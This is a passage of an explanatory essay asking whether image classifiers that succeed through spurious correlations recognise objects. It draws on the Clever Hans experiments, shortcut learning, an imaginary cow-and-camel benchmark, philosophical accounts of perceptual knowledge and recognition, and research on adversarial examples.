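# Can a model that succeeds through spurious correlations be said to recognise objects?

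## Clever Hans, three imaginary classifiers and the question they raise

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", for what the picture shows. Engineers collect many pictures that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes out the rule it uses. The best classifiers have for years scored as well as people on some standard tests of naming objects. But researchers keep finding classifiers that get the right answer from something other than the object, such as the grass behind a cow or a line of text in the corner of the photograph.

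Does such a program recognise cows? To recognise a thing is to identify it as the individual or the kind it is, but people disagree about what more that takes. They disagree partly about what the word means and partly about how much a run of correct answers can show about the ability behind them. Psychologists faced the second problem with a horse, Clever Hans, long before image classifiers existed.

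### The horse in the courtyard

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a Russian trotting horse called Hans much as he might have taught a child, using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. By 1904 he was showing the horse daily, free of charge, in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot and moved his head for "yes" and "no". When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, counted the visitors' hats and umbrellas, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, worked out dates, and showed which note to remove from a chord to make it pleasant.

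Many people suspected a trick, but the suspicion was hard to defend because Hans answered strangers, including some sceptics, when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched for signals, found none, and signed a statement that ruled out intentional aid. They recommended a proper investigation, which Stumpf led that autumn. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the full account.

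He began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that nobody else could see, and mixed these trials with others in which the questioner had looked at the card. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of the 49 trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer and in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner did. Von Osten asked the questions in one run. When the card was an 8, Hans tapped 14 before von Osten had seen it and 8 afterwards. When it was a 4, Hans tapped 8 before von Osten had seen it and 4 afterwards.

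To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. He got 3 out of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated the same sums and knew the totals, he got 29 right. In tests with written words on placards, he got none right out of 12 when the experimenters didn't know the answer and 14 out of 14 when they did.

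Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. To find out which sense it came through, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. The questioner then stepped into view and repeated the problem. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. In another 11 trials, the observers could not be sure whether he saw the questioner. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

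An attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily this experiment could have gone wrong. Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans seemed to be right about half the time without seeing anyone, which would have suggested that sight mattered rather little.

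Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, as if to watch the horse's hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten relaxed and his head jerked upward, and Hans stopped. From later measurements on other people, Pfungst estimated that von Osten's jerk could not have exceeded a fifth of a millimetre. Neither von Osten nor the other questioners knew they were making the movement, and Pfungst noticed his own only after he had seen von Osten's. In the laboratory, Pfungst then played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers, and 23 of them gave him the same involuntary signal.

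Pfungst also made the movements on purpose. Lowering his head was enough to start Hans tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort went the same way. This is better evidence than the trials with ignorant or hidden questioners, which show only that Hans needed a visible person who knew the answer. The deliberate movements show that the cues were enough on their own, and that the arithmetic had no effect on Hans's answer even when the questioner knew the correct one.

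Pfungst credited Hans with perceiving small movements much better than the average person can. Over years, the horse had learned something difficult, but it was different from what his teacher believed he was teaching.

Psychologists gave his name to the *Clever Hans effect*, in which a cue that the examiner neither intended nor noticed produces correct answers. Machine learning researchers now use the term too. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings collected for medical research, applies it to models that perform well by exploiting features that are irrelevant to the task but correlate with the labels. *Model Science* (2025) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reason". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Pfungst's horse to a classifier that identified photographs of horses by a copyright tag printed on many of them. *Reproducibility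 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such predictors as common in safety-critical medical tasks.

Unlike the cue in a photograph, Hans's cue came from a person who knew the answer, so it was about as reliable as that person. The cue in a photograph comes from a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between cue and label that holds in the data at hand but not because the cue belongs to the labelled object (writers dispute the exact definition). For example, grass goes with cows because of where farmers keep cows and where photographers find them.

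### Training, testing and shortcuts

The usual way of checking a classifier would not catch this. Engineers take one large collection of labelled pictures and split it at random into two parts. They use one part, the *training data*, to adjust the program. They hold back the other, the *test set*, and count how many of its pictures the finished program labels correctly. A *benchmark* is a test set that the whole field shares, with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems.

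Because the split is random, the two parts have the same make-up. If 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass, so will about 95% of the cows in the test set. This is an *in-distribution* test, which the technical literature calls "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Because the test pictures are new, it guards against a program that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not against one that has learned to detect grass. Guarding against that requires an *out-of-distribution* test, on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures of cows on beaches.

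In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network, a program made of layers of simple adjustable units, on the toy task of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

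Around this example they arranged all possible decision rules, meaning all the ways of getting from a picture to a label, as a set of nested groups:

- The widest group holds every rule there is, useless ones included. "Answer *star* if the picture has a white pixel" is useless here, since moons have white pixels too.
- Inside it lie the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these fail on fresh pictures from the same source. Engineers call that overfitting, and memorising the training set is the extreme case.
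- Further in are the rules that also pass the in-distribution test. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
- At the centre is the *intended solution*, which goes on working in out-of-distribution tests. Here it is the rule that goes by shape.

In this scheme, a *shortcut* is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails when conditions change. Adding test pictures from the same source will never distinguish the three rules for stars and moons. A test set with randomised sizes will expose the pixel-counting rule, and one with randomised positions will expose the positional rule.

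This scheme relies heavily on the word "intended". Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution depends on the observer, and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. Nothing in those pictures shows that the experimenters meant shape. The network that went by position made no error by the only standard it was given. Its design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

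The toy case is too simple to show a further difficulty, which is that an out-of-distribution test covers only the changes someone thought to make. A rule that still works when the stars change size and position might fail when they are upside down. Calling a rule the intended one therefore always partly assumes that it would pass tests nobody has run.

### Cows and camels

The stock example in this literature is a cow on grass, and the rest of this discussion uses a version with made-up numbers. Imagine testing three classifiers on a benchmark of 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. In 95% of them, the animal stands in its usual setting, cows on grass and camels on sand. The other 50 photographs are split evenly between cows on sand and camels on grass.

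The *grass rule* labels a picture "cow" if the background is grass and "camel" if it is sand, whatever the animal. The *shape rule* uses the animal's outline and ignores the background. It gets 5% of pictures wrong on either background, perhaps because some animals are lying down or half hidden by a fence. The *mixed rule* uses both outline and background. It is always right when the animal and background agree, and right 60% of the time when they conflict.

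Suppose someone cuts out the animals and pastes them onto new backgrounds to make two more test sets. In the shuffled set, a random half of the cows and a random half of the camels stand on grass and the rest stand on sand, so the background carries no information about the animal. In the swapped set, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

| | Usual backgrounds | Shuffled | All swapped |
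|---|---|---|---|
| Grass rule | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape rule | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixed rule | 98% | 80% | 60% |

On the usual backgrounds, the mixed rule gets all 950 agreeing pictures and 30 of the 50 conflicting ones right, for a total of 980. On the shuffled set, it gets all 500 agreeing pictures and 300 of the 500 conflicting ones, for a total of 800. Every picture in the swapped set is a conflict, so it gets 60 per cent right.

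Anyone who chose by the benchmark would pick the mixed rule, and would have no reason to prefer the shape rule to the grass rule. The mixed rule's lead does not depend on the exact figure of 95%. If *q* is the share of pictures in which animal and background agree, the grass rule scores *q*, the shape rule always scores 0.95, and the mixed rule scores *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), or 0.6 + 0.4*q*, which is more than 0.95 whenever *q* exceeds 0.875. So the mixed rule beats the shape rule on any test set in which more than seven pictures in eight show the usual scene. Ordinary photographs of cows and camels could easily exceed that share.

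The grass rule and the shape rule each get 50 pictures wrong in the original test, but they get different pictures wrong. The grass rule's errors are exactly the 50 animals in unusual settings, whereas the shape rule should miss only two or three of those. Sorting the errors by background would reveal this difference without any new photographs. Someone would have to suspect the background first, though, and the people watching Hans spent months suspecting other things, such as hats, hands and carrots in pockets.

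A program that guessed would score 50% on the swapped set. To score 0%, the grass rule must be tracking the background perfectly rather than answering at random. The mixed rule's 60% is a better result than it seems, because the background pushes it towards the wrong answer on every image. Something about the animal must therefore be affecting its answers.

In Geirhos and colleagues' scheme, the grass rule is clearly a shortcut and the shape rule is the intended solution. The mixed rule fits neither category well, because it loses 38 points between the first set and the last but doesn't collapse. It may still be the most realistic of the three, since Geirhos and colleagues write that for real networks a familiar background can be as important as the object, and sometimes more so.

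### Performance and competence

The grass rule does well on the benchmark but arguably lacks the ability that the benchmark was meant to test. Cognitive scientists describe this as a gap between *performance* and *competence*. Chomsky (1965), writing about language, defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". What people say on a given occasion depends on their knowledge but also on memory, attention, distraction and error, so performance is an imperfect guide to competence.

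Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains the distinction with three everyday failures that look alike from the outside. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who can't follow a sentence with three nested clauses has run out of working memory, and may know the grammar perfectly well. But an English speaker who understands nothing of a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

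To tell such cases apart, researchers need experiments that remove the obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them objects floating in mid-air, a test that requires no control of the hands, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Firestone takes this to show that they had known about falling all along. The same approach can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since the difficulty remained even when he did not have to speak, it became more reasonable to say that the ability was missing.

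A system can also have an ability and still fail a test of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. Neither passing nor failing, then, settles whether a student is competent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends this point to AI systems built on language models, where a model that cannot reply in the format a test demands may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

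This can become an excuse, as it did with Hans. Von Osten explained the trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer by saying that the horse could tell, lost respect for the questioner and played the fool. His defence has the same form as the one psychologists offer for the babies, that the knowledge is there but something is keeping it from showing. We can't dismiss it just because it is convenient. But the rest of Pfungst's evidence counts against it, above all the deliberate jerks of the head. A horse that could add would have had no reason to tap 14 for three plus four when the questioner knew the answer was seven.

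The terms need a slight adjustment for classifiers, since it is far from clear that a classifier knows anything. *Performance* can mean how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and *competence* its underlying ability to meet that standard under suitable conditions. The shape rule would perform badly on blurred, thumbnail-sized pictures but be no less competent. The definition does not specify which conditions are suitable, and much of the debate is about that choice. The grass rule meets the standard exactly as often as the shape rule if the suitable conditions are ordinary photographs of cows and camels, but it falls short if they have to include cows on beaches.

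It is also unclear why the mixed rule scores 60% on the swapped set. It may distinguish the animals poorly and therefore rely on the background, or it may distinguish them very well but have the background override the result in many cases. Either would produce the scores in the table. Photographs of the animals against plain grey might show which explanation is right, because a program that distinguishes the animals well should do much better without a misleading background.

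There are four main answers to whether such systems recognise cows. The first is that the grass rule does not, however often it gets the label right, because it relies on the wrong cue. The second is that recognising things means telling them apart reliably, so any cue that reliably predicts the animal will do, and the grass rule recognises cows wherever cows stay on grass. The third is that we cannot tell from either the 95% or the 0% whether a system recognises cows until someone has tested the underlying capacity fairly, with the obstacles to showing it removed. The fourth is that recognition requires something inside the system to represent the cow itself.

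## The view that success through the wrong cue is not recognition

The grass rule would label a photograph of an empty meadow "cow". People who deny that it recognises cows can build their case on that one mistake:

1. To recognise cows, a system must be able to tell cows from things that are not cows.
2. The grass rule gives the same answer to a cow on grass and to the same grass with no cow on it.
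3. So it cannot tell cows from things that are not cows, and it does not recognise them, however often its label is right.

This argument does not depend on the benchmark score. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, the grass rule would score 100% and the argument would be just as strong. The mistake is also plausible, since Geirhos and colleagues write that a real network may label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep.

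The empty meadow is not quite a fair test, though, because the three imaginary programs can answer only "cow" or "camel". Even the shape rule has to pick one, and we would learn very little from its choice. A better test keeps the grass and swaps the cow for a camel. The shape rule will then usually change its answer, while the grass rule never will, so it is hard to deny that the grass rule fails to respond to the animal. People can still dispute whether recognising cows requires telling them apart from other things, and if so, from which things.

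### Barns, wolves and an automatic door

Philosophers have argued for a similar requirement for knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) proposed that a person knows something by perceiving it only if they can distinguish the actual situation from relevant situations in which that belief would be false. He connected this with an old use of "know" to mean "distinguish", as in Hamlet's claim to know a hawk from a handsaw.

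In Goldman's main example, a man called Henry is driving through the country and naming things for his son: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. The barn is real and in full view, and Henry has excellent eyesight. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not passed any yet, and his evidence is the same as before. Most people now want to withdraw the claim that he knows, because he would have called a fake a barn too. Goldman's explanation is that the fakes make it a relevant possibility, no longer a remote one, that Henry is looking at a fake, and Henry could not tell a fake from the real barn in front of him.

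The simplest version of this test is too strict. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake wolves for dogs, so he would still have believed he was looking at a dog if a wolf had been there. It would be absurd to deny that he knows the dachshund is a dog. He thinks "dog" in this case because of the long body, small size and droopy ears, none of which a wolf has. Goldman therefore counts an alternative against someone only if it is a *perceptual equivalent*, meaning that it would produce the same belief through an experience that is the same in every respect that matters to the belief.

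This refinement separates the grass rule from the shape rule, which their benchmark scores could not do. On the usual backgrounds, about one in 20 of the pictures that either rule labels "cow" shows a camel. But the shape rule mislabels only awkwardly placed camels, which, like Oscar's wolf, look quite different in outline from a cow standing in plain view. For the grass rule, every grassy picture is a perceptual equivalent of every other, because only the grass affects its answer. Whenever it labels a cow correctly, it would have given the same label to a camel in the same place.

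Goldman was writing about people, who have beliefs and experiences, and a classifier may have neither. But he thought his account also explained why it is tempting to say that an electric-eye door "knows" you are coming. The door reliably distinguishes something in front of it from nothing. He added that it knows "at least that something is coming". The door would also open for a dog or a suitcase, so it detects an obstacle and not a person. By the same reasoning, the grass rule does recognise grass.

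How demanding this requirement is depends on which alternatives are relevant, and Goldman left that question open. It is unclear, for example, whether a fake barn would still matter if the only one stood in Sweden. The facts of the situation may settle the question, but Goldman was more attracted to the idea that the word "know" leaves it partly open, so that people take an alternative more seriously when it is likely, resembles the actual situation, or has just been mentioned. A person who has been reading about cows on beaches may therefore hold the grass rule to a higher standard than someone who has only thought about farms. In the imaginary benchmark, at least, camels on grass are surely relevant, since they make up 25 of the 500 grassy pictures.

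### From knowing to recognising

Dietz (2022), in *Recognition*, gives reasons to think that recognition, whatever it is, involves knowledge. The paper distinguishes several uses of the verb, three of which matter here. A person can recognise a particular thing, such as their own car; a kind, as when an ornithologist looks at a bird and identifies the species; or that something is so, for instance that a friend is unhappy.

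Recognising that something is so fairly clearly requires knowing it, since it sounds contradictory to say that John recognises that Pluto is a dog but doesn't know it. Dietz uses examples to argue that recognising a particular thing requires knowledge too. Maria has to pick out her husband from four men of similar build in four dimly lit cages. She can see no difference between them, follows an irrational hunch and happens to choose correctly. It would be implausible to say that she recognised him. In a second version, a pink light falls on her husband's cream shirt and makes it look like the shade of pink he usually wears. Maria now has a decent reason for her correct choice, but it still seems wrong to say that she recognised him. If neither true belief nor justified true belief is enough, then recognition plausibly requires knowledge.

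Maria in the second version is rather like the grass rule, because she gets the right answer from the pink light falling on her husband and not from anything about him. But the light fell on him by chance, whereas grass goes with cows for lasting reasons. The example is also about recognising an individual, while a classifier sorts things into kinds. Dietz suggests that knowledge connects the various uses of "recognise", so it seems reasonable to extend the argument to kinds, though the examples don't include such cases.

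Knowledge may not be enough for recognition either. John sees a blurred figure in the distance, and a friend with better eyesight tells him it is the person who served him pizza yesterday. John now knows who it is, but he would naturally say that he can't recognise him from that distance. Dietz tentatively suggests that recognition has to come from a distinct memory system of the kind psychologists study as "recognition memory". That might rule out every classifier, whichever cues it used. Even without this theory, the example shows that a system could reliably establish that there is a cow in the picture and still not recognise the cow.

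The philosopher Alan Millar explains perceptual knowledge by *recognitional abilities*. In *Knowledge and Reasons for Belief*, he describes someone who can tell goldfinches by their look. On seeing one, that person exercises the ability and thereby knows that a goldfinch is there. A lucky guess doesn't count, because Millar (2009) holds that to exercise such an ability is to acquire knowledge. Byrne (2021), reviewing Millar's later book in *Knowing By Perceiving, by Alan Millar*, repeats his example of an apprentice gardener who correctly judges a flower to be a rose but has not recognised it, because the apprentice could just as well have called a peony a rose.

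On this account, whether a person has the ability depends partly on where they are. *Perceptual-Recognitional Abilities, Barn Facades and the problem of Individuating Environments* (2007), a blog post about one of Millar's papers, gives the example of a hill of silk azaleas that nobody could tell from real ones by looking. Even an experienced horticulturalist cannot recognise azaleas there.

Dietz objects that Millar's theory is unclear about which use of "recognise" it relies on. Millar holds that seeing that there are tomatoes in a basket is a matter of recognising the tomatoes as tomatoes, the basket as a basket, and so on. If this means recognising that something is so, the theory amounts to saying that we learn one fact by sight through learning others, which may be true but isn't very illuminating. If it means recognising a thing, the theory is implausible. A person can see that one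 unfamiliar object is next to another without recognising either, and can see that there are no rats in front of them without recognising anything at all. Byrne has a related worry that if recognising a robin is the same as exercising the ability to recognise robins, the ability doesn't explain much.

These objections do little to weaken the case against the grass rule. That case depends only on the modest claim that recognising a kind takes some ability to tell it from other things, not on a theory of how we know things by sight. But anyone making the case must avoid the same ambiguity. "The classifier recognised the cow" could mean that it picked out an individual cow, identified the animal as a cow, or registered the presence of a cow somewhere in the picture. Nobody claims the first, but much of the disagreement about the grass rule comes from switching between the other two meanings.

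### Morgan's Canon and the rats that smelled the paint

The grass rule is imaginary, so we know exactly what it responds to. But researchers who test an animal or a real network usually start with only its answers, and they need a policy for what to conclude from them.

Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint on the walls, and the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. The story rests on a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

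Comparative psychologists have a rule for such cases called *Morgan's Canon*. As Lloyd Morgan worded it in 1903, we should never explain an animal's activity by higher psychological processes if lower ones can fairly explain it. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version for machine learning, which is never to credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results.

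This is sound advice about what to check first. If a model can score 95% by detecting grass alone, then that score is no reason to believe it detects anything more. Researchers can sometimes check for this directly by testing a program that lacks the information the task seems to need. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which a program had to answer questions about a film without receiving the film. If such a program does surprisingly well, then a good score on those questions is weak evidence that any other program has followed the film.

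But the canon does not justify concluding that the ability is absent. The shape rule also scores 95% on the usual backgrounds, and grass detection would explain that score equally well. Someone who concluded that the shape rule is a shortcut because a shortcut would explain its score would be wrong. The philosopher Elliott Sober has similarly objected that Morgan's Canon guards against the mistake of crediting an animal with a capacity it lacks, but not against the mistake of denying it one it has. He thinks researchers should look for evidence that favours one explanation over the other. Always preferring the lower explanation may also conceal a bias against non-human systems, if people never apply that preference to one another.

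It isn't always clear which process is lower, either. Clever Hans responded to tiny head movements, which is presumably a lower process than doing arithmetic, but many people who can add would find following such movements impossible. For a network, detecting grass and detecting an outline are both calculations on pixels, and it is hard to see how a scale of psychological evolution would rank them.

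So the canon is a reason to withhold credit for recognition until someone has run the right test. For the grass rule, the test is pictures of camels on grass. The failure on those pictures is direct evidence and does not depend on a general preference for simple explanations.

### Where cows never leave the grass

But suppose a model uses the grass rule in a region where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. If recognitional abilities depend on the environment, the model seems to be able to recognise cows there. A fake barn in Sweden doesn't stop Henry from knowing that he sees a barn at home, so it is unclear why cows on distant beaches should count against the grass rule.

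Some of Millar's own examples make this harder to resist, because they involve cues that are not part of the thing they reveal. Millar imagines a community where police officers live in houses of a particular style. Unknown to the locals, houses elsewhere in the same style have no officers in them. He thinks a local can still tell from the style of a house, and so know, that an officer lives there. He says much the same about telling from wet streets that it has been raining, even if people somewhere else habitually spray water about. He calls this second ability recognitional.

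But in the police example, the community changes the house's style if no officer lives there, whereas grass remains when a cow walks away. Even where every cow stands on grass, plenty of grass has no cow on it, and the grass rule would label all of it "cow". The rule therefore works only where every patch of grass has a cow on it. No countryside is like that, but a collection of photographs can be, if it shows only cows and camels and none of the camels are on grass.

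In the wet streets example, a person also has to distinguish wetness left by rain from wetness left by car washing or street cleaning. A comparable rule for cows would have to distinguish grass with a cow on it from other grass, which the grass rule can't do. Millar (2011), in *Why Knowledge Matters*, says that a trained gamekeeper can know from tracks on a path that deer have passed, but not just from the fact that deer have usually passed by that time of day, however probable that makes it. This distinction also counts against the grass rule, because grass shows where cows usually are, which makes it more like the deer's routine than their tracks.

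That still leaves the closed collection of photographs, where every grassy picture contains a cow. The defender of "no" can reply that Henry goes by features of the barn, such as its walls and roof, while the grass rule uses no feature of the cow. Goldman's full definition supports this reply. It says that a person knows by perception that an object is a barn only if the object causes an experience that leads to the belief, and the cow plays no part in producing the grass rule's answer.

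*The scope of perceptual knowledge* discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a traffic officer who sees from the length of some tyre marks that a driver was speeding. The officer need not have seen the driver, and his knowledge about the driver depends on his seeing the marks. Byrne explains that Millar, in his later book, likewise distinguishes between knowing something through an indicator, such as knowing from the letters on the doormat that the postman has been, and knowing what a thing is by the way it looks.

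The reply partly succeeds. It shows that even in the closed collection, the grass rule at best establishes that a cow is present, much as John learned who was standing in the distance because his friend told him. But the reply also adds the requirement that the rule tell cows from other things by the cows' own features. The original argument required only an ability to tell them apart, which the grass rule provides in the closed collection. If someone thinks recognition is just reliable discrimination, the reply gives them no reason to accept the added requirement except how English speakers use the word "recognition".

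The requirement is also somewhat vague. A cow's hide is part of the cow, but it is less clear whether an ear tag, a bell or a shadow is. The requirement is not sufficient either, because a rule that responded only to hide would use a feature of the cow but would still label a cowhide rug "cow".

A further difficulty is deciding where one environment ends and another begins. *Perceptual-Recognitional Abilities, Barn Facades and the problem of Individuating Environments* describes a driver who comes to a fork, with fake barns down one road and only real ones down the other. The driver tosses a coin and takes the road with the real barns. That road could count as a good environment or as part of a bad one. According to the post, Millar accepted in conversation that some such cases will have no clear answer. Avery Archer, in a comment on the post, thought that the driver does have the ability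 to recognise barns on that road, just as an athlete who can jump over six feet on Earth has that ability even though he could not do it on Jupiter.

For a classifier, the environment might be the benchmark, the farm that installed it, or anything anyone might photograph. The verdict on the grass rule can depend on which one we choose, and nothing inside the program determines which choice is correct.

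### The mixed rule

The mixed rule, which is right 60% of the time when outline and background conflict, is even harder to judge with a yes or no. If we replace cows on grass with camels, its answer will change for about six camels in ten and remain "cow" for the other four. So there is no single answer to whether it would still have labelled the image "cow" if the animal had been a camel.

The idea of a perceptual equivalent doesn't settle the matter. The outline has some influence on the mixed rule, so a camel on grass differs from a cow on grass in a way that matters to the rule's answer. This seems to excuse the rule's mistakes about camels, as it excused Oscar's mistakes about wolves. But the dachshund's own features were enough to make Oscar think "dog", whereas when the mixed rule labels a cow on grass correctly, its answer may depend mostly on the grass.

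Millar's account fits the mixed rule better because it allows for success rates. *Knowing by Perceiving*, Phillips's review of Millar's book, describes the book's example of the tennis player Roger Federer, who can serve aces but doesn't serve one every time. On Millar's account, Federer's ability is to serve them at a suitably high rate. Byrne, in another review, adds the case of a novice birdwatcher who can recognise a robin only when it appears in the most stereotypical way. Millar's account implies that the novice has the ability to recognise robins, but that it is poor compared with an expert's.

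The mixed rule may have a poor version of this ability. But when the background is misleading, it does only slightly better than a coin toss, which few people would call reliable. When the background carries no information, it is right 80% of the time, which might be good enough for counting animals in holiday photographs but not for deciding which animals to vaccinate.

"Know" describes a state, whereas Dietz argues that "recognise" describes an event. A person can recognise several times in a week that they are not drinking enough water, but it makes no sense to say that they knew it several times. We could therefore judge the mixed rule one picture at a time. In some pictures the outline would have produced the right label without the grass, and even someone who denies that the grass rule recognises cows might allow that the mixed rule recognised those ones. In others, which count equally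 towards its benchmark score, the label was right only because the cow was standing on grass.

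## The view that any cue that reliably predicts the object will do

On this view, a classifier recognises cows wherever its labels reliably match the animals, whichever cue it uses. It can do so even if, like the grass rule, it never responds to the animal itself. A vending machine identifies coins by their weight and width and never checks the head stamped on them, but people readily say that it recognises a pound coin. The machine's job is to sort coins, which it does reliably, and a classifier's job is also to sort.

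The best argument for this view is that training adjusts a classifier until its labels match those in the training data, and nothing in that procedure makes a tail or an ear a better clue than any other pattern that occurs with the label equally often. People prefer tails and ears partly because they can see them. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, and can tell apart patches of plumage that look identical to us. It would be odd to say that these animals are using the wrong cue. Likewise, if a pattern that looks like noise to a person predicts the object, calling it wrong may only mean that humans do not use it.

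Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers rely on many patterns of this kind. Their evidence comes from mistakes on adversarial examples, which at first seem to count against the classifiers.

### Pandas, gibbons and fragile features

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model's answer changes while a human's does not. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes others, including patterned glasses that led a face-recognition system to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

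To make such a picture, a program works out how changing each pixel would affect the network's score for the wrong label. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Alterations made for one network often fool others with different designs and training pictures, and even produce the same wrong label. This counts against one early explanation, that networks had picked up accidental quirks of their own training pictures, because an alteration that exploited one network's quirks should have had little effect on another.

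Ilyas and colleagues explain this by saying that the networks have all learned the same fragile but informative patterns. They define a *feature* as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a two-class example, the label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and E denotes the average over pictures from a given source.

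- A feature is *useful* if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ greater than 0. It tends to be high for cows and low for camels.
- A useful feature is *robust* if E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ greater than 0. The minimum is over every small alteration δ that an attacker may make, so the feature still points to the right class after the worst of them.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of 0 or more.

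For example, suppose a faulty camera made every cow picture one grey level brighter than average and every camel picture one grey level darker. Nobody would see the difference, but the brightness feature would be +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, so E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] would be 1, the highest possible value. An attacker who could change each pixel by two levels could reverse the feature's sign in every picture and lower this average to −1.

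The background is also a feature. If grass counts as +1 and sand as −1, then *y* · *f* is +1 in 950 pictures of the imaginary benchmark and −1 in the other 50. The average is 0.90, the same as for the shape rule's answers. A tiny change to a picture cannot turn grass into sand, so grass, as people see it, is a robust feature in this sense, even though it does not belong to the object.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

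If fragile features really are informative, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on two collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and trucks. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs of animals in nine broad groups. The experiment went as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled pictures.
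2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In the random version, they drew it by lot. In the shifted version, they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all the dogs became frogs.
3. They altered each picture slightly until the network gave it the target label. If the largest alteration they allowed in CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over a picture, each colour value would change by little more than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
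4. They filed each altered picture under its target label. To a person, the result was an ordinary photograph of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures only.
6. They tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
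| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, although almost everything a person could see in their training pictures was either unrelated to the label or indicated the wrong one.

The shifted version is better evidence, despite its lower scores. With random labels, the alterations might have added faint traces of visible features that went with the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on robust features only and got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test pictures from the random version, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. The same method got 6.81% from the shifted version, which is worse than guessing. The visible features in that version are misleading, so a network that relied on them would call dogs frogs.

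Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring the network against the shifted labels, and it matched only 16.2% of them. They then repeated the experiment, but made the alterations with a network they had trained to resist attacks. This time the network trained on the altered images got 5.8% of the true labels right and matched 65.5% of the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible features. The ordinary network's alterations must have contained something about real frogs that the resistant network's did not.

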